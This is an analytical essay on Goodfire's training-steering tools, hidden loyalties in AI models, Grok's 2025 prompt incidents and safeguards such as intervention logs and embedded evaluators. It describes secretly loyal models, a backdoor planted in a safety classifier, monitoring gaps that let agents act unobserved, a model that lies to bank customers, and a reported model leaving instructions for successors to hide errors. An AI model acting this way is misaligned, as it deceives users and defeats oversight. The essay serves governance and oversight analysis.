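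Most of the known adjustments to Grok in 2025 were to its system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before a conversation begins. On May 14, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One user who asked about a baseball player's salary got a reply about attacks on white farmers. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, telling Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that the company admitted the change had bypassed its review process. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February. After the May incident, it published its prompts.

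In early July xAI changed the prompt on purpose, after Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". The new version told Grok to be politically incorrect. Fortune reported that Grok, citing the conservative Heritage Foundation, told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". The New York Times gave successive versions of Grok the questions from an ideology survey. By July 11 Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those on government and the economy, according to an excerpt published by FlowingData (2025). But its answers had moved to the left on about a third, mostly those on social issues such as abortion.

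Within days of the change, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update that had restored old instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, which it said led Grok to echo extremists. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The prompt was the immediate cause, but training probably contributed. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he wasn't surprised, because models like Grok first learn from unfiltered internet text (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025).

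The case closest to a hidden loyalty came the same month, apparently without anyone instructing the model to behave that way. When users asked Grok 4 what it thought about a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions first. xAI explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but, as xAI's product, should find out what the company or Musk had said. If that is right, the behaviour came from what the model had learned in training, including who made it. xAI changed the prompt again, adding an instruction for Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok (Willison, 2025).

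These explanations come mostly from xAI, and outsiders can read its published prompts but cannot inspect its training. Still, none of the cases is known to have involved a deliberate attempt to train a political view into the model. Changing a prompt is easier, since a company can do it in minutes without retraining the model. The results can be just as easy to spot and undo, as with the "white genocide" replies, which stopped within hours.

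A prompt's effect also depends on what the model has already learned. Researcher David Rozado gave eleven political tests to 24 language models, including Grok, and found that most answered left of centre. According to The Decoder, the lean appeared in models that had been through post-training but not in the underlying models. Ordinary training can therefore give a model political leanings, perhaps without anyone choosing them, so it would be unfair to say that intentional design is what first puts values into AI.

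Musk couldn't easily give Grok the values he wanted. He owned the company and had complained publicly about "woke" AI, yet a third of Grok's answers moved in the opposite direction from the one he wanted. This lack of control limited what he could do with his power. A reliable steering tool would remove that limit for anyone in his position, but it isn't clear that such a tool exists. Political views are probably more like the traits that Goodfire has struggled to change than like simple ones such as playfulness.

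Ho also thinks such tools could be useful for removing nationalist or ideological bias from models trained abroad. A country that depends on foreign models might well want to do this. But someone has to decide which answers are biased, and the same method could replace one government's view of a disputed border with another's.

Kwon and colleagues think that regulation, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties that companies disclose, for example in a published value specification. The Grok cases partly support this, since public criticism led xAI to reverse several changes and publish its prompts. Scrutiny can also work without the company's help. A team at MIT asked a dozen leading models 12,000 election questions almost every day from July to November 2024 and collected more than 16 million answers. Repeated questioning like this could reveal a shift in a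 model's answers, whether a prompt or training caused it. *Don't Change My View* (2025) proposes a more specialised check for ideological steering, adapted from a method for detecting unauthorised use of a company's system prompt.

A sudden change like Grok's is easy to notice. If a company instead used training to shift a model's answers slightly in one direction on a few subjects over several releases, users would have no prompt to read and no strange outputs to complain about. Regular testing might still detect the trend, but it would be hard to tell whether anyone had intended it.

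### One vendor behind many models

A company that sells steering tools could affect many models without owning any of them. Goodfire's terms for Silico, as of June 2026, partly show what such a vendor sees and keeps. The customer owns its models, weights and training data, and Goodfire may use them only as necessary to provide the platform. The customer also owns its "workflow data", which includes its instructions, the agent's actions, intermediate results, analyses and evaluations. But Goodfire gets a permanent and irrevocable licence to use this data to train, improve and sell its platform, and it can extend that licence to others. Goodfire owns the usage data, such as logs and records of which functions people use.

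Goodfire may not use workflow or usage data in a way that identifies the customer or reveals its confidential information, except for purposes such as providing the platform. Part of a customer's model or training data can count as workflow data if it appears in a prompt, report or test result.

The terms therefore allow Goodfire to learn a lot about how its customers change their models, including what they tried and how well it worked. They don't show what Goodfire actually collects. An enterprise customer that runs Silico on its own infrastructure may share less, and its order form may contain different terms.

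This is an inference, but each project could improve Silico's agent and so attract more customers, whose projects would improve it further. A newer competitor wouldn't have those past projects to learn from. Many software markets work this way, and the usual worry is high prices, but this product also influences what other companies' models learn.

The agent also reflects its maker's judgement. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that Goodfire's researchers write their "research taste" into every skill and prompt the agent uses. He sees this as one of the product's main attractions, and it probably is. But if the researchers overlook a side effect that deserves attention, every customer who trusts the agent could overlook it too.

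Leaving could be awkward too. The property that a customer must give up when its contract ends includes the probes, diagnostics and evaluations that Goodfire provides. A developer that relied on one of Goodfire's probes to monitor a model might then have to replace the monitor. (It is unclear who would own a probe that the agent built during the customer's own project, since the customer owns the outputs of its workflow.)

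To see what a shared vendor does to the risk, suppose ten developers each build their own steering tool, and each tool has an independent 2% chance of a serious hidden flaw. The chance that at least one developer has a flawed tool is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, but the chance that all ten do is practically zero. If they all buy the same tool, and it also has a 2% chance of a flaw, the chance that anyone is affected falls to 2%. But then everyone is affected. (The numbers are invented.)

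A specialist vendor may make fewer mistakes than ten developers working alone, so sharing a tool could be safer for problems like a bug that makes models too wordy. But sharing a tool is much more dangerous if the flaw is a hidden loyalty. When developers work independently, people who suspect one company's model can compare its answers with another's, because a single plotter is unlikely to have corrupted both. A flaw in a shared tool could put the same loyalty into every model they might use for comparison.

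A shared vendor would be an attractive target for the same reason. *AI Integrity* (2026), on defending AI systems against tampering, lists supply-chain compromise and recruiting insiders among the ways a state could reach a developer's models. It describes an insider as limited to what one person can access. At a vendor whose software runs inside many developers' training systems, one person's access could extend to many developers' models.

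Safety tools can be compromised too. Kwon and colleagues cite an experiment in which a few dozen corrupted training examples planted a backdoor in a safety classifier without weakening it enough for testers to notice. They advise governments to buy AI from several vendors and to get their evaluation tools from a source independent of the systems being evaluated. Buying from several developers gives less protection than it seems to if they all steer their models with the same product. And an evaluation tool from Goodfire wouldn't be independent of a model that Goodfire's tools had helped train.

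Frontier developers aren't known to depend on Silico. The users named on The Cognitive Revolution include Prime Intellect and the AI infrastructure company Baseten, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own interpretability teams. Goodfire currently depends on Anthropic and OpenAI, because Silico's agent runs only on their models. A hidden loyalty in one of those models could, in principle, influence the agent's work on a customer's model.

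### Open models and cheap tools

Balsam defended open-weight models as protection against cyberattacks, but a similar argument applies to values. People who dislike how one company's chatbot handles politics can use an open model instead, and a newspaper or university can train one further to suit its readers or students.

Cheap tools make it more realistic for outside researchers to check models for hidden loyalties. A group that can't afford a research contract with Goodfire might be able to pay for a Silico subscription. Goodfire also offers grants for researchers in AI safety and the life sciences. When a model's weights are open, anyone can read its activations, so researchers can do this without the developer's permission. They can also keep checking for years, using tools developed after the model's release.

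Open weights help most against a company's influence over political opinion, since that influence depends on people having no other models to use. But most people use whatever chatbot comes with their phone or search engine, so an alternative that only specialists know about won't change much. Open weights help less against a loyalty hidden in a closed model that an army or a government has adopted, because outsiders still can't examine that model.

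Open weights also do not always come with open training data, though Olmo's do. Lamerton and Roger found the loyalty most readily in the training data.

The same openness also lets more people train a secret loyalty into a model. Lamerton and Roger built their secretly loyal models from open-weight ones that anybody can download. A political party or a foreign intelligence service could do the same, then release the result as a helpful, free assistant. People who chose it to avoid a large AI company's influence might then be influenced by someone they can't identify.

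## What has Goodfire promised, and what holds it to its promises?

Most of the risks described so far depend partly on whom Goodfire works with and what it helps them do. Its founders have announced some limits on both. McGrath stated most of them in February 2026, first in his essay on intentional design and then in an online forum discussion about Goodfire's new funding, and Balsam added to them in his August interview. None of these statements is a contract. Goodfire describes its mission on its About page as building "the next generation of safe and powerful AI", but the page has no safety policy that would turn the founders' statements into company rules.

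### Testing before a frontier training run

The strictest-sounding limit concerns frontier models. In Goodfire's 5 February essay, McGrath discussed the worry that interpretability tools lose their value as a check once developers also train with them. He wrote that any solution would have to be "extensively tested before being allowed anywhere near a frontier training run".

He didn't say who would do the testing, what result would count as a pass, or whether anyone outside Goodfire would see the results. Goodfire could satisfy his statement by running private tests and grading them itself.

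The essay calls for tests, which could give mixed results, but McGrath set a stricter condition in the forum discussion. He said he would endorse using the technique in a risky situation, such as a frontier training run, only if Goodfire found "a strong solution to the train/test issue". But he didn't promise that Goodfire would refuse to sell the technique to a developer who wanted it sooner, and a company can overrule its chief scientist.

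If Goodfire broke either promise, the breach would happen inside a developer's training system, where few people outside the two companies could see it. Nobody can reliably tell from a finished model's answers which tools its developer used to train it. The breach would probably come out through a leak, a research paper or an outside assessor with access to the training code. Goodfire would then lose some trust and perhaps some staff, but it would face no automatic penalty, because the two statements gave no customer, regulator or member of the public a right to enforce them.

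Balsam's position is looser. He has warned about training against deception, but he told The Cognitive Revolution that he wouldn't forbid any broad class of technique. He would judge each use by its details and by how closely the developer measured the effects. That is a reasonable way to run research, but it gives outsiders no clear way to tell when Goodfire has gone too far.

### Self-improving superintelligence

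Some people fear that AI systems will soon build more powerful AI systems, which will do the same in turn, until the result far exceeds human abilities. McGrath wrote in the essay that he doesn't want to create superintelligence this way and that Goodfire isn't trying to. On the forum he made this an explicit commitment and said he was surprised that he needed to. In August Balsam said that some critics seemed to imagine Goodfire was secretly doing such work, and that it was not.

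McGrath's explanation is that Goodfire's scientific aims don't require a general superintelligence. He wants to extract knowledge from models that already far outperform people in one field, as AlphaFold does in predicting the shapes of proteins.

The commitment covers Goodfire's own work, but what it means for customers is much less clear. Silico's agent runs machine-learning experiments, and Balsam describes the product as AIs that can debug other AIs. A customer who uses it to automate post-training, as Prime Intellect does, is automating one part of building a model. This is far from superintelligence, but a developer trying to automate the whole process would need to automate many such parts. Neither founder said at what point Goodfire would stop helping customers.

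Balsam wants to speed up research as much as possible, because he thinks both the benefits of AI and the means of reducing its risks come from research. He also said it would be ideal to build perhaps one more generation of models and then pause for a while. He signed the letter calling for international cooperation to slow AI down, which commits him but not the company. These views are consistent, but Silico can't speed up only the research he would like to continue during a pause.

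A secret attempt by Goodfire itself would need a lot of computing power, and many employees would know about it. Helping a customer with such an attempt would be far harder to spot, because each project could look like ordinary debugging.

### Publishing the research

McGrath wrote in the essay that Goodfire expected to release "substantial amounts" of its interpretability work. This matters because his plan to use some tools in training and others in testing depends on having a wide variety of them. Six months later, Balsam said the company had published nearly all of its research.

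Goodfire has a fairly good record here. It published the hallucination experiment and the work on preference data in enough detail for outsiders to find their weaknesses. Cammarata's essay on reading individual neurons, which Hindustan Times covered, came out on 15 October.

Still, Goodfire could withhold a lot and publish "substantial amounts". McGrath has held back some of the algorithms that select what a model learns, which are the ones critics most need to test. Outsiders can't check "nearly all" because they don't know how much Goodfire hasn't published. They would notice within months if the company stopped publishing altogether, but they might never notice if it kept one important method to itself.

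### The pledge McGrath declined to make

The forum discussion began when someone asked whether Goodfire's $150 million was a big deal. One critic thought it was a mildly big deal, because there was now a company whose whole value lay in using interpretability tools to measure misalignment and then training against the measurement. McGrath replied with a link to his essay and the two commitments about frontier training and superintelligence.

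The critic thanked him but asked how Goodfire could promise not to work on self-improving superintelligence without also promising not to serve the leading AI companies. Those companies, the critic said, had all stated that they aimed to build it within two or three years.

McGrath answered that they were highly unlikely to be among Goodfire's main customers, because they would be terrible customers commercially. Any of them would want exclusive use of the technology, so Goodfire would need an enormous payment to make up for losing all other buyers. But a company facing a bill that large has every reason to build the technology itself, and this technology is close to what these companies already do well. Goodfire would also have to reveal its methods to fit them into the buyer's training system, and the buyer could then easily continue without Goodfire.

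He then gave three reasons why Goodfire didn't pledge to refuse such customers. Goodfire might want to sell them tools for monitoring finished models, which he considered almost certainly harmless. If it found a training method that met his high standard, the method would be useless unless someone applied it to the models that mattered. There might also be intermediate techniques that helped alignment while making models only slightly more capable.

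He did answer the request, by refusing it. His first two reasons are hard to fault, since a safety method that never reaches the most dangerous models doesn't do much for safety.

The third is much broader than it sounds. His examples of intermediate techniques included reducing hallucinations, adjusting a model's behaviour in response to plain-language feedback, and controlling what a model learns from preference data. These describe most of what Goodfire has published on intentional design. He attached his earlier caveats, so he presumably wouldn't sell a technique that spoiled the tools for checking a model. But a customer and a critic could easily disagree about whether a given technique did so.

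The critic accepted that these companies might not be ordinary customers and became somewhat more trusting. The critic's main remaining worry was that one of them would buy Goodfire after a period of partnership. That would remove most of the commercial obstacles McGrath had listed, because the owner wouldn't have to worry about Goodfire revealing its secrets or losing its other customers.

They also disagreed about how much the training work mattered to the business. Another participant thought it was one of several directions and not crucial to Goodfire's profits, and McGrath confirmed this. The critic had heard the opposite second-hand, from unnamed people who had worked with Goodfire or knew its staff well.

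### Is it too much trouble for a frontier developer?

McGrath expected the best techniques to require major changes to a developer's training system. Nanda had a similar view and took some comfort from it. He argued that frontier developers have tuned those systems so heavily that using a model's internals in training would be extremely troublesome. He expected developers to do it only if the gains were large and there was serious political will inside the company.

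Critics replied that the simplest version, which adds a probe's reading to the score in post-training, needs no major change.

The participant defending Nanda's view conceded that this version would be only fairly annoying. The developer could let the model write its answer as usual, then process the finished text again with the probe attached. That takes extra computation, and people running a very expensive training run are rightly wary of added complexity, so the gain would still have to be significant. Retraining the probe periodically would be harder, though one participant doubted it would be much of an obstacle.

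The awkwardness therefore protects against idle experiments more than against a determined developer, and Goodfire is working to reduce it. Within three weeks of McGrath's essay, the company published a post about collecting activations from a model with a trillion parameters. Balsam has since said that Goodfire repeated its work on preference data with models as large as Kimi K3. Model size is therefore no longer much of an obstacle, though these are open models, and fitting the same tools into a closed developer's private system would take more work.

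### What the money rewards

Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced the $150 million round on the same day that McGrath's essay came out. The investment firm B Capital led the round, which also included Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Goodfire had raised $7 million in 2024 and $50 million in 2025, so the three rounds total $207 million. Investors who buy into a company at a $1.25 billion valuation expect it to become worth much more, and the forum critic couldn't see where that growth would come from if not from frontier training. Nanda was puzzled too, though he thought that scientific discoveries might pay well or that investors might be making a speculative bet.

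Goodfire's sales language does little to rule out selling to frontier developers. Its funding announcement says it works with teams building "high-stakes or frontier systems" and invites inquiries from organisations that want "custom, interpretable, frontier models". "Frontier" can also describe the best model in a field such as biology. But SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) had already reported plans for "targeted initiatives with frontier model developers", which almost certainly means developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Anthropic invested in that round.

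Goodfire's named customers and partners fit McGrath's account better. The funding announcement lists Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, which works on models of DNA. Goodfire and Prima Mente, which builds biological models, found a new class of possible markers for Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire has also used probes to detect personal information for Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. Most of this work is science or monitoring. Balsam says only a small part of Goodfire's research goes into steering training, though he expects that part to grow.

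### The approach from OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times that summer while their staff tried to understand what had gone wrong, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

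IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of this reporting, says that a senior OpenAI manager proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or working with it in some other way. It also reports that the companies didn't agree on a sale, and that Goodfire's management thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers.

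If that account is right, the forum critic had foreseen the offer months before it came. McGrath had said at the time that the leading companies would be terrible customers because each would want exclusivity, and an offer to buy the whole company fits that. But Goodfire's reported reason for turning it down, that it saw more money in selling to many developers, conflicts with his view that such a business was unlikely. "AI developers" could, however, mean smaller companies than OpenAI.

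A sale would have severely tested the February commitments. A buyer takes over a company's contracts but has no duty to honour a founder's forum posts. McGrath could have resigned in protest, but the new owner would have kept the technology.

Goodfire still ended up working inside OpenAI, on a smaller scale. On 16 November OpenAI announced that Goodfire and three outside organisations that specialise in evaluating AI (METR, Apollo Research and Transluce) would place staff in the company to assess its models and safeguards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Goodfire as saying it will use its platform to "monitor training runs, debug undesired behavior, and improve alignment". According to IT之家, Goodfire's researchers will have access to internal signals from the training process.

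None of this clearly breaks a promise. McGrath never pledged to refuse OpenAI, and he had specifically kept open the possibility of selling monitoring tools, though he meant monitoring models in use, not during training. Debugging comes closer to breaking a promise. If Goodfire finds a feature linked to deception and OpenAI adjusts its training data until the feature fades, OpenAI hasn't trained on Goodfire's reading directly, but this is the slower kind of damage that Amodei warned about. Whether it counts as using "this kind of technique" in a frontier training run depends on how one interprets McGrath's sentence.

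Goodfire's position as an assessor is also awkward. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings. Goodfire had recently discussed selling itself to OpenAI, and one of its shareholders is OpenAI's closest rival. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, calls Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four. By comparison, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out what its staff will assess over six weeks, what they expect to publish and under what conditions they will work.

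### Who could hold Goodfire to its word

Employees are most likely to know if Goodfire breaks a promise. In the forum discussion, the critic said that the company had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticise it, and that some of these agreements were secret. Someone bound by a secret agreement can't explain why they are keeping quiet, so outsiders can't tell whether former staff have no complaints or aren't allowed to make them.

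McGrath accepted this as a fair reason for distrust. He said that Goodfire no longer included such clauses in its default paperwork, that it wouldn't be appropriate to go into details, and that he hoped people would judge the company by its future actions. This change helps new employees, but he didn't say whether Goodfire had released the people who had already signed, or whether it might still ask for such a clause in individual cases, such as a settlement with a departing employee.

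Shareholders have a little legal power to hold Goodfire to its promises. In its 2024 seed-funding announcement, Goodfire called itself a public benefit corporation "dedicated to advancing humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems". Such a company can make profits, but its founding document also names a public purpose. If Goodfire incorporated in Delaware, as most American start-ups with venture funding do, its directors must balance that purpose, the shareholders' financial interests, and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. They must also report to shareholders at least every two years on how the company has pursued that purpose.

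Under Delaware law, only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue over this balance. At Goodfire's February valuation, 2% is worth about $25 million. Anthropic couldn't reach 2% alone with the stake it bought in 2025. IT之家 reports that Anthropic invested $1 million, which is 2% of the $50 million round, and the round bought only part of the company.

The shareholders who could sue are probably venture capital firms, which would profit from a large contract with a frontier developer. They would also have a weak case. Courts usually defer to directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, and selling interpretability tools to OpenAI arguably advances humanity's understanding of AI.

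That leaves public pressure, and OpenAI's assessment programme shows both its use and its limits. On 12 September Altman pledged to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Sixty-five days later OpenAI announced a narrower programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, which it expects to deepen over time.

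In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomed the programme as far better than nothing but said it didn't meet Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI justified the programme by citing a voluntary agreement with the White House, without mentioning the September pledge, which looked to him like a retreat.

Nobody could force OpenAI to keep Altman's promise to give assessors access like an employee's, but anyone can compare what the assessors got with what an OpenAI employee can see. McGrath's "strong solution" is much harder to check, so Goodfire could fall well short of what he meant and still plausibly claim to have kept its word.

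## Which safeguards could a developer adopt, and how would each fail?

Outsiders could check a company's promises more easily if the company kept good records and let someone else read them. A developer that steers its models' training could adopt several safeguards without waiting for a law, but only some produce such records. This section follows one invented request through each safeguard.

A bank builds a customer-service assistant on a developer's model. The bank is the model's operator, the business that writes its standing instructions, and the bank's customers are its users. The bank complains that the assistant argues with its instructions. A product manager at the developer then asks the training team to make the next model more deferential to its operator. An engineer opens a training-steering tool, finds features labelled "questioning instructions" and "offering alternatives",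 and sets the tool to suppress whatever training would teach the model about them.

The new model stops arguing, as the bank wanted. But suppose it has also learned to lie, which nobody asked for. The bank doesn't want the assistant to mention a cheaper account, so the old model told customers it couldn't discuss other accounts. The new model tells them there aren't any.

The same request could also have a more sinister motive. When a developer uses its own model internally, the developer is the operator, so a model that defers more to operators will also defer more to whoever writes the company's internal instructions. A manager who wanted that could file the request and give the bank's complaint as the reason.

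### A published value specification

The two best-known value specifications are OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. Both explain whose instructions a model should follow when instructions conflict. In the Model Spec, OpenAI's own rules come first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's. Anthropic compares the operator to a fairly trusted employer, whose reasonable instructions an employee will often follow without asking why.

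Both also protect users from the operator. Under Anthropic's constitution, an operator may limit what Claude discusses, but Claude should still tell users when it can't help with something, so they can look elsewhere. Under this rule, the bank's model could stop arguing but could not deny that the cheaper account exists. A tester comparing the new model with the text would have grounds to call the denial a fault.

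A written specification can't make a model comply. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against flattering users when, in April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter them so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The rule did make it hard for anyone to claim that the flattery was intended.

A specification is easy to publish, but the developer then has to answer for every departure from it. The developer can most easily avoid this by wording the specification vaguely, since many instructions could count as "reasonable". A specification may also not cover every model. Anthropic's constitution applies to its mainline, general-access models, and the company says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A specification with the same limit might not cover a model customised for a bank, or one that only the developer's staff use.

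Intentional design would create a further problem, because a developer could publish one constitution and train with another. If a language model used a constitution to judge what to keep from each training example, as McGrath hopes, the wording would affect training directly. The developer could give the model a version with an added sentence about deference, and nobody could discover this by reading the published version.

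### Public input

With a specification, a few employees still choose values for millions of users. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried an alternative called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked roughly 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on one another's statements and could add their own, and the researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution.

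The public's constitution shared roughly half of its ideas with Anthropic's, and put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. A small model trained on the public's version did about as well on language and maths as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias.

Little of this visibly reached the product. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle about respecting disability rights to Claude's constitution and credited the experiment. It sought comments on the 2026 constitution from outside experts and earlier Claude models. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, compared their views with its Model Spec and changed some passages.

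A survey of this size is cheap for a frontier developer, but the company still chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. Most people would probably agree that an assistant should follow lawful instructions from the business that provides it, and most would probably also say that a bank's assistant mustn't lie about a cheaper account. The result of a consultation on the bank's request would depend on which of the two the company asked about.

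In practice, the developer wouldn't consult the public about a bank's request to steer a model. Consultations happen every year or two and cover the text of the specification, while the bank's request would arrive between consultations and leave that text unchanged. The public would be consulted about the change only if the developer had agreed in advance to count any steering of how a model treats operators and users as an amendment to the specification.

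### A record of every intervention

A record of how developers steer training matters especially for intentional design. This claim is an inference from how the method works, since nobody has reported a developer using it to hide a change.

An investigator who wants to know what a model learned would normally start with its training data, where Lamerton and Roger had their best results when they looked for hidden loyalties. But if a developer can choose what the model learns from each example, the dataset no longer shows what training taught it, and two developers could publish identical datasets but end up with opposite models. McGrath writes in the Goodfire essay that a developer might reverse a lesson and use examples of pirate talk to remove pirate talk. By the same logic, a dataset full of conversations in which an assistant refuses a bank's improper instructions could make a model more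 obedient.

Training data has never been enough to predict everything a model will learn. Nobody predicted from a set of insecure code that GPT-4o would start suggesting violence after training on it. But an investigator with the data and the ordinary training code could repeat the run and test the result. To do the same with intentional design, the investigator would also need the feature dictionary and its labels, the judge and its instructions, and a list of what the tool kept, dropped or reversed.

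A useful record would state who asked for each intervention and why, who approved it, which features the tool changed and by how much, and which version of the constitution the judge read. It would also identify the model before and after the intervention.

To stop anyone from quietly editing old entries, the developer can link them with a hash function. This is a calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint, and changing even one letter of the file gives a completely different fingerprint. If *e*ₙ is the newest entry and *h*ₙ₋₁ the fingerprint calculated at the previous entry, then

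*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *e*ₙ)

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means that the two are joined end to end. Because each fingerprint depends on the one before, changing an entry from March changes every fingerprint since March. The developer could still recalculate the whole chain, so someone outside the company has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint.

Web security offers a precedent. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Major browsers now reject certificates without proof of entry in public logs, which use a more elaborate version of this chain. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. The logs are useful because browsers enforce them and website owners have a reason to check them. A private log of training interventions has neither advantage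 unless the developer arranges it. For instance, the developer could make its release system reject any model whose fingerprint isn't the last entry in the chain.

OpenAI already keeps some kind of records. Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes terms under which the company will show its "training intervention records" to one group of outside assessors. That phrase does not specify what the records contain or whether staff can alter them.

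### Approval by two people

The record becomes more useful if the training system blocks an intervention until two people have approved it. Anthropic announced a similar rule for access to its model weights in May 2025, though mainly to prevent theft rather than changes to a model's values. The system itself has to enforce the rule because people can bypass a review process, as someone did with xAI's process for Grok's prompt.

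The second approver of the bank's request would see that the engineer planned to suppress "offering alternatives" and might ask why. They could approve it on condition that someone tests whether the model still tells users what it can't discuss. This is the earliest anyone would be likely to catch the accidental harm. If nobody caught it then, the record would help an investigator find the cause months later.

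The sinister version is harder to stop because the stated reason is true. If both approvers report to the executive who wants a more obedient model, the second signature adds very little protection. The approvers should come from separate parts of the company, and at least one of them should be able to refuse without risking their job.

Both approvers also depend on the feature labels. A feature labelled "questioning instructions" may also be active when the model warns a user about a scam, and the approvers would not learn that from the request form.

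Staff time would cost more than storage. To use invented numbers, if the tool processes a million examples and records 100 decisions for each, at five bytes per decision, the log takes up 500 megabytes. If two people each spend half an hour reading each of 40 requests a week, the reviews take 40 hours, or one full-time job. With more requests, approvers would be tempted to approve them without reading them.

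The chain also can't reveal an intervention that nobody recorded. To check for one, an outsider could repeat the next stretch of training from a saved version of the model, using the recorded settings, and compare the results. But large training runs don't repeat exactly, so a small unrecorded change could pass for ordinary variation.

An AI agent that carries out the steering shouldn't be able to edit the log either. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during its training for future versions to hide errors from the user.

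### Staged access

A vendor such as Goodfire could set stricter requirements for more dangerous models and let customers do more as it learns who they are. Goodfire did a little of this when it let safety researchers apply for access to the features it had removed from Ember.

Companies that make DNA to order have a more developed system. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, screen both the sequence and the customer. Someone ordering a harmless gene faces few questions, but someone ordering part of a dangerous virus has to show a legitimate use. Screening the customer as well as the request also suits steering tools, since a hospital and a criminal may make the same technical request.

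Such a policy could start from Balsam's distinction between small and large models, but tests of what a model can do would make a better threshold than its size, especially for biology models. The vendor would have to repeat the tests after steering, because steering can make a model more capable. The vendor could also require a second review of any attempt to change any model's refusals, honesty or obedience.

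Staged access mainly protects against misuse by strangers. It would seriously disadvantage some legitimate users, such as a student with no institutional affiliation or a start-up in a country where the vendor can't verify identities. It also fails when a rejected customer finds a less careful vendor or does the work alone with an open-weight model.

The policy would probably do nothing about the bank's request, because the developer is a well-known company with verified staff, the sort of customer the policy is designed to approve. If the developer builds its own steering tools, no vendor is involved. Only the rule about obedience might delay the request, and only if the vendor were willing to question one of its largest customers.

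### Evaluators inside the company

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) described outside assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add to evidence about safety. Such tests can show that the new model lies about the cheaper account, but only if an evaluator asks about it. To learn why the model lies, the evaluator needs to see how the developer trained it.

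Outside evaluators began to get more access in early 2026. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside assessments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) then committed Anthropic to evaluators who work permanently inside the company. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants them to check whether the company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and examine training pipelines as well as finished models. Altman later pledged employee-like access at OpenAI.

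If developers kept these promises in full, this would be the strongest safeguard. An evaluator with an employee's access could read the bank's request, the approvals and the log, ask the engineer what happened, and test the model before release.

Anthropic named its first evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, six days after the essay. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic promises access "comparable to an employee's" but adds that no standards yet exist for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

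OpenAI tried a version of this over the summer. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and kept its devices on the premises. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers were not free to say what it had removed.

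The terms that Apollo Research accepted in November are better in some ways. As thezvi quotes them, OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months. UA.News reports that they can query intermediate versions of models and see rewards and reasoning from reinforcement learning runs, but only for agreed claims, models and periods.

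The choice of claims matters because Apollo will assess only the four that were agreed on. It will look for signs that training rewarded subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. A model that defers more to its operator is doing what its developer intended, so the bank's request falls outside the four claims even if it appears in the intervention records that Apollo receives.

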